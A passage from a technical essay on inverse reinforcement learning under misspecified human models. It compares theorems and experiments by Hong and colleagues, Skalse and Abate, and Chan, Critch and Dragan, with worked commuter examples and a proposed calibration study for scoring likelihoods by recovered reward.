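Their negative theorem applies to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any dataset and any divergence above zero, they can construct a person whose policy stays within that divergence of the model in every state and under every reward, but whose reward the algorithm gets badly wrong. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines which end they prefer. Someone with θ near 0 should pick low numbers, but this person also greatly overvalues a band around 1 that is so narrow it barely changes their overall policy. The observer sees them pick 1 and infers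 a θ near 1.

According to the theorem, the error is more than half the largest possible squared distance. This bound is too strong, because an estimate in the middle of a range can't be that far from any point in it. The same argument does guarantee an error of at least a quarter of the largest possible squared distance.

Hong and colleagues doubt that this happens in practice, and they seem right. The quirk has to affect exactly the actions in the dataset, and the person in the construction would hardly ever act inside such narrow bands, so they would almost never produce such a dataset.

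Their positive theorem says that

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E_s[D(s)]

where the left side averages over datasets and the right side over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. If we plot the log of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c.

With unlimited data, the proof is short. θ̃ has the lowest loss, so the curvature means that the loss at θ* is higher by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. The loss at θ* is only D above the noise ceiling, and the loss at θ̃ can't be lower than that ceiling, so c/2 times the squared distance is at most D.

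Suppose the observer in the first example wants to estimate the value gap itself. The softmax with β = 1 turns 60% into a gap of 0.41 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.35. If the observer considers only gaps of up to 1 in either direction, c is 0.197 and the bound is 0.41, close to the actual error. If they consider gaps of up to 4, c falls to 0.018 and the bound rises to 4.6, although the estimate is the same. With a freely fitted habit term, the likelihood is flat and there is no bound.

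Log-concavity can also fail when an action is attractive for two different reasons. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is best only when θ is below 4 or above 6. An observer who sees the person go up has two possible explanations, and a slightly wrong model could favour the wrong one. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound where log-concavity fails could make a catastrophic error without noticing.

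The theorem also leaves out sampling error. It assumes that the true reward fits the data best under the true policy, so a perfect model would have zero error after a single demonstration.

### A better fit with a worse reward

Hong and colleagues conclude that refining the human model will steadily improve the reward. Their theorem shows only that the upper limit on the error falls if c stays the same, so the error itself can still rise.

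Suppose a commuter passes two junctions equally often, and at each one the better road is worth 1 point more. They take the better road 86% of the time at a well-signposted junction and 60% of the time at a confusing one. An analyst who assumes a softmax with β = 1 at both junctions predicts 73% for each. That is too low for the first junction and too high for the second, but the errors cancel when the analyst fits a single gap to both, so the inferred gap is still about 1 point.

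The analyst then improves the model by adding the correct effect of the signposts. The divergence falls from 0.045 to 0.020. At the rewards the analyst infers, the loss above the noise ceiling falls further, from 0.045 to 0.007. But the inferred gap is now 0.62, because nothing cancels the mistake at the confusing junction any more.

This example also shows that the bound is hard to use in practice, because it depends on the model's fit at the true reward, and an analyst who doesn't know that reward can measure only the fit at the inferred one.

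### The Lunar Lander test

Hong and colleagues tested their optimistic view on simulated people and on a policy learned from real people. The simulated people underestimated how often they would slip on a grid, discounted the future too steeply, misjudged the power of a spacecraft's engines, or had not finished learning to fly it. In each case, when the divergence was small, the reward error was small too.

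For the human test, ten people played Lunar Lander, and the unknown reward parameter was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues pooled the recordings, trained a policy to imitate the players, and used that policy as the "true human". The assumed model followed it with probability α and a near-optimal policy otherwise. As α rose, both the divergence and the reward error fell.

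This is weaker evidence about people than it sounds. The algorithm had to explain the behaviour of a single policy that imitated ten players, and pooling them removes much of what makes human errors hard to model, such as stable differences between players and their habits. The assumed model was also improved by mixing in the policy it was meant to match. At α = 1 the two are identical, so with enough data the error should disappear. A researcher improving a model by hand might correct how it represents the players' view of gravity but leave out their slow reactions. That case is more like the commuter with two junctions.

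Every experiment also had just one unknown number. That makes recovery much easier than it would be with a separate reward for every state.

### What unlimited data can and cannot correct

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which kinds of people an algorithm can observe and still infer the right reward, given unlimited data. Their answer depends on how much of the reward has to be right.

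If the learned reward only has to identify the best policy, the noisy-rational model with the optimal Q works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If the reward has to rank all policies correctly, the model works only for people who are noisy-rational, although their β may differ from the assumed one. Suppose a commuter values the motorway at 10, the river road at 9 and the hill road at 6, but takes them on 72%, 8% and 20% of days respectively. The algorithm correctly learns that the motorway is best, but it also ranks the hill road above the river road, so it recommends the wrong road when the motorway is closed.

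Even the weaker condition fails if most people choose a worse option, as they did with the towers in the study by Kwon and colleagues.

The result on β is compatible with the finding of Ghosal and colleagues that guessing β too high does harm, because the two studies treat rewards differently. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size, so a wrong β only rescales them. Ghosal and colleagues fixed the size of the rewards and used only a few answers.

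Wrong discount factors are much more damaging. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that for the standard models, any mismatch in the discount factor, however small, can produce a large error in the reward. For example, suppose a commuter can drive straight to work or stop at a café on the way. We add 900 points to their reward for reaching the café and subtract 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If the commuter's discount factor is 0.90, the change is worth 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so their behaviour stays the same. At a discount factor of 0.91, it is worth −10.

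An observer who assumes 0.91 sees the same behaviour in both cases and so infers the same reward. But at 0.91 the two true rewards differ by 10 points on the café, so the observer must be wrong about at least one of them. With a smaller mismatch, larger bonuses and penalties would have the same effect.

Wrong beliefs about the environment cause a similar problem. On a slippery grid, for example, a step to the right might go straight or drift to either diagonal, each with probability one third. A reward of 3 for a straight move and 0 for a diagonal one has the same average as a reward of −3 for a straight move and 3 for a diagonal one. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first reward favours going right and the second penalises it.

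### Why the conclusions differ in tone

Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the discount factor has a limited effect on the inferred reward, while Skalse and Abate prove that the effect can be very large. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward. This assumption excludes cases like the café example, where the rewards with and without the bonus produce identical behaviour, so the likelihood is flat between them and c is zero. Hong and colleagues call identifiability "orthogonal" to their subject, but the café example suggests that the two are hard to separate, because a small modelling error distorts the inferred reward most where the likelihood is flat.

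Even without flat directions, their bound can be too loose to use. For a person with discount factor γ* and a model with γ̃, they show that the divergence is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is about 670. Guessing uniformly among five actions never has a divergence above 1.6.

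Hong and colleagues measure reward error by squared distance. Skalse and Abate object that this can be large between rewards that rank policies the same way and small between rewards that rank them in opposite order. For example, reward values of 10, 9 and 6 are 14.7 units from 20, 18 and 12, which give the same ranking, but values of 0.01, 0.009 and 0.006 are only 0.03 units from their negatives. Skalse and Abate instead use a STARC metric, which removes the parts of each reward that never affect the ranking of policies, scales the rest to length 1, and halves the distance between the results. It gives 0 for the same ranking, 1 for the opposite ranking and about 0.71 for unrelated rewards. This measure is better for an analyst who wants to plan with the reward, and Hong and colleagues accept that theirs has limits.

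Using the STARC metric, Skalse and Abate show that no continuous model, including the noisy-rational one, is safe against arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy. With the tiny values above, a commuter with β = 1 takes the motorway on 33.39% of days, and with the opposite values on 33.28%, a difference that a slight disturbance could hide. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that this proof concerns rewards very close to zero, which are probably rare. For the noisy-rational model, setting a minimum size for the part of the reward that affects the ranking would solve the problem. Setting one for the whole reward would not, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of parts that cancel out, like the café bonus.

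A model fails Skalse and Abate's test if it has even one bad pair of rewards, while Hong and colleagues' positive theorem averages over datasets and visited states. Skalse and Abate describe how to make their analysis probabilistic by checking robustness only on a set of rewards that probably contains the true one. Restricting the rewards can remove a failure. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are best. But nobody has a well-tested account of which rewards are likely for real people.

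The optimistic results seem to be the better guide when the reward has a few unknown weights on features that people plausibly care about, and the pessimistic results when the reward is a neural network that can reward any state.

Observing a person in several environments can remove some of the flat directions. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose each new environment by how much curvature it adds where earlier demonstrations left little. If the demonstrator is noisy-rational with a known β, the shortfall from planning with the inferred reward shrinks roughly as 1/n over n rounds, in every available environment. If the demonstrator departs from the model, an extra error remains, proportional to how suboptimal they are.

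### Biases that reveal preferences

A perfectly rational person can be a poor demonstrator. They always take the motorway whether it is better than the river road by 1 point or by 4, so their choices don't reveal the size of the gap. Someone with β = 1 takes the river road on 27% of trips if the gap is 1 point and on 1.8% if it is 4. Three river-road trips out of ten are therefore over 400 times as likely under a 1-point gap as under a 4-point gap.

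Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that many other departures from rationality help in the same way if the observer models them correctly. They simulated people with eight kinds of bias or noise, including optimism, short foresight and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 random environments with 64 possible rewards. They scored each inference by its log loss, −log P(true reward | demonstrations), which is 4.16 for an observer who has seen no demonstrations. Every kind except a distorted response to gains and losses had at least one setting that led to better inference than rational behaviour. With demonstrations of 30 steps, moderate optimism was the most informative.

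In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, they varied how far ahead the driver planned. The observer knew the planning horizon.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability of the true reward | Similarity of estimated and true reward | Return from planning with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

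The last two columns come from a second algorithm that returns a single estimate, and the best possible similarity is 1. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their reward, so the observer learned almost nothing beyond the initial 25%. When drivers planned fewer steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, which revealed their preference.

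Assuming noisy rationality instead of the true bias hurt reward inference, and in the random environments it could leave the observer worse off than ignoring the demonstrations. A wrong model can do this by making the observer confident in the wrong reward. After watching the commuter who has never heard of the motorway take the river road five times, an observer with β = 1 has a log loss of 5.0, compared with 0.69 before any trips.

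Part of this gap may arise because Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations of short-sighted people, fitting β reduced regret, so a lower β would probably have narrowed the gap here too.

In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. So did an observer who mistook a short horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse. This is encouraging, but each simulated person had only one bias, while a real person may be short-sighted, inattentive and tired at once.

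### Scoring likelihoods by the reward they recover

Chan and colleagues used simulations because researchers can't observe a real person's reward to check what an algorithm infers. Calibration tasks partly solve this problem. An experimenter can tell participants the reward, hide it from the algorithm, and score each likelihood by how well the algorithm recovers the reward when using that likelihood.

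For example, a driving game could award points for speed, scenery and smoothness, with a weight of −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each. That gives 64 possible rewards, including the opposite of each one. Each participant would play under five of them. The analyst would fit β, the planning horizon and any habit terms on four, infer the fifth from the participant's driving, and repeat this until each of the five had been inferred. Participants should practise first because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, earlier work on modelling people's suboptimality assumes that their policy stays fixed.

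Each likelihood would then get several scores:

- the held-out loss on the participant's choices, given the true reward
- the log loss on the true reward, where anything above 4.16 is worse than not watching
- the regret from planning with the inferred reward on the same map
- the regret on a new map, with different roads and delays

The separate scores matter because they can rank models differently. In the driving table, a horizon of 3 gave the more accurate reward, but a horizon of 5 gave the better return. Testing on the new map would reveal rewards that explain the old behaviour but fail when the environment changes. As a useful check on the analysis, a likelihood that ignores the reward should score exactly 4.16 on the second measure.

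Ghosal and colleagues came close to this design with seven participants, but compared only a fitted β with a default. Knox and colleagues found that their regret model led to better predictions and better policies, but they fitted it to comparisons rather than demonstrations. A larger study could include models of lapses, limited foresight and policy distributions, and test them on people and rewards that were not used for fitting.

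The experimenter could then check whether the likelihoods with the lowest held-out loss also recover the best rewards. If the two rankings agree across many tasks, researchers have some reason to choose likelihoods by held-out loss when the reward is unknown. If the rankings disagree, a lower loss on real trips is weak evidence that the inferred reward has improved.
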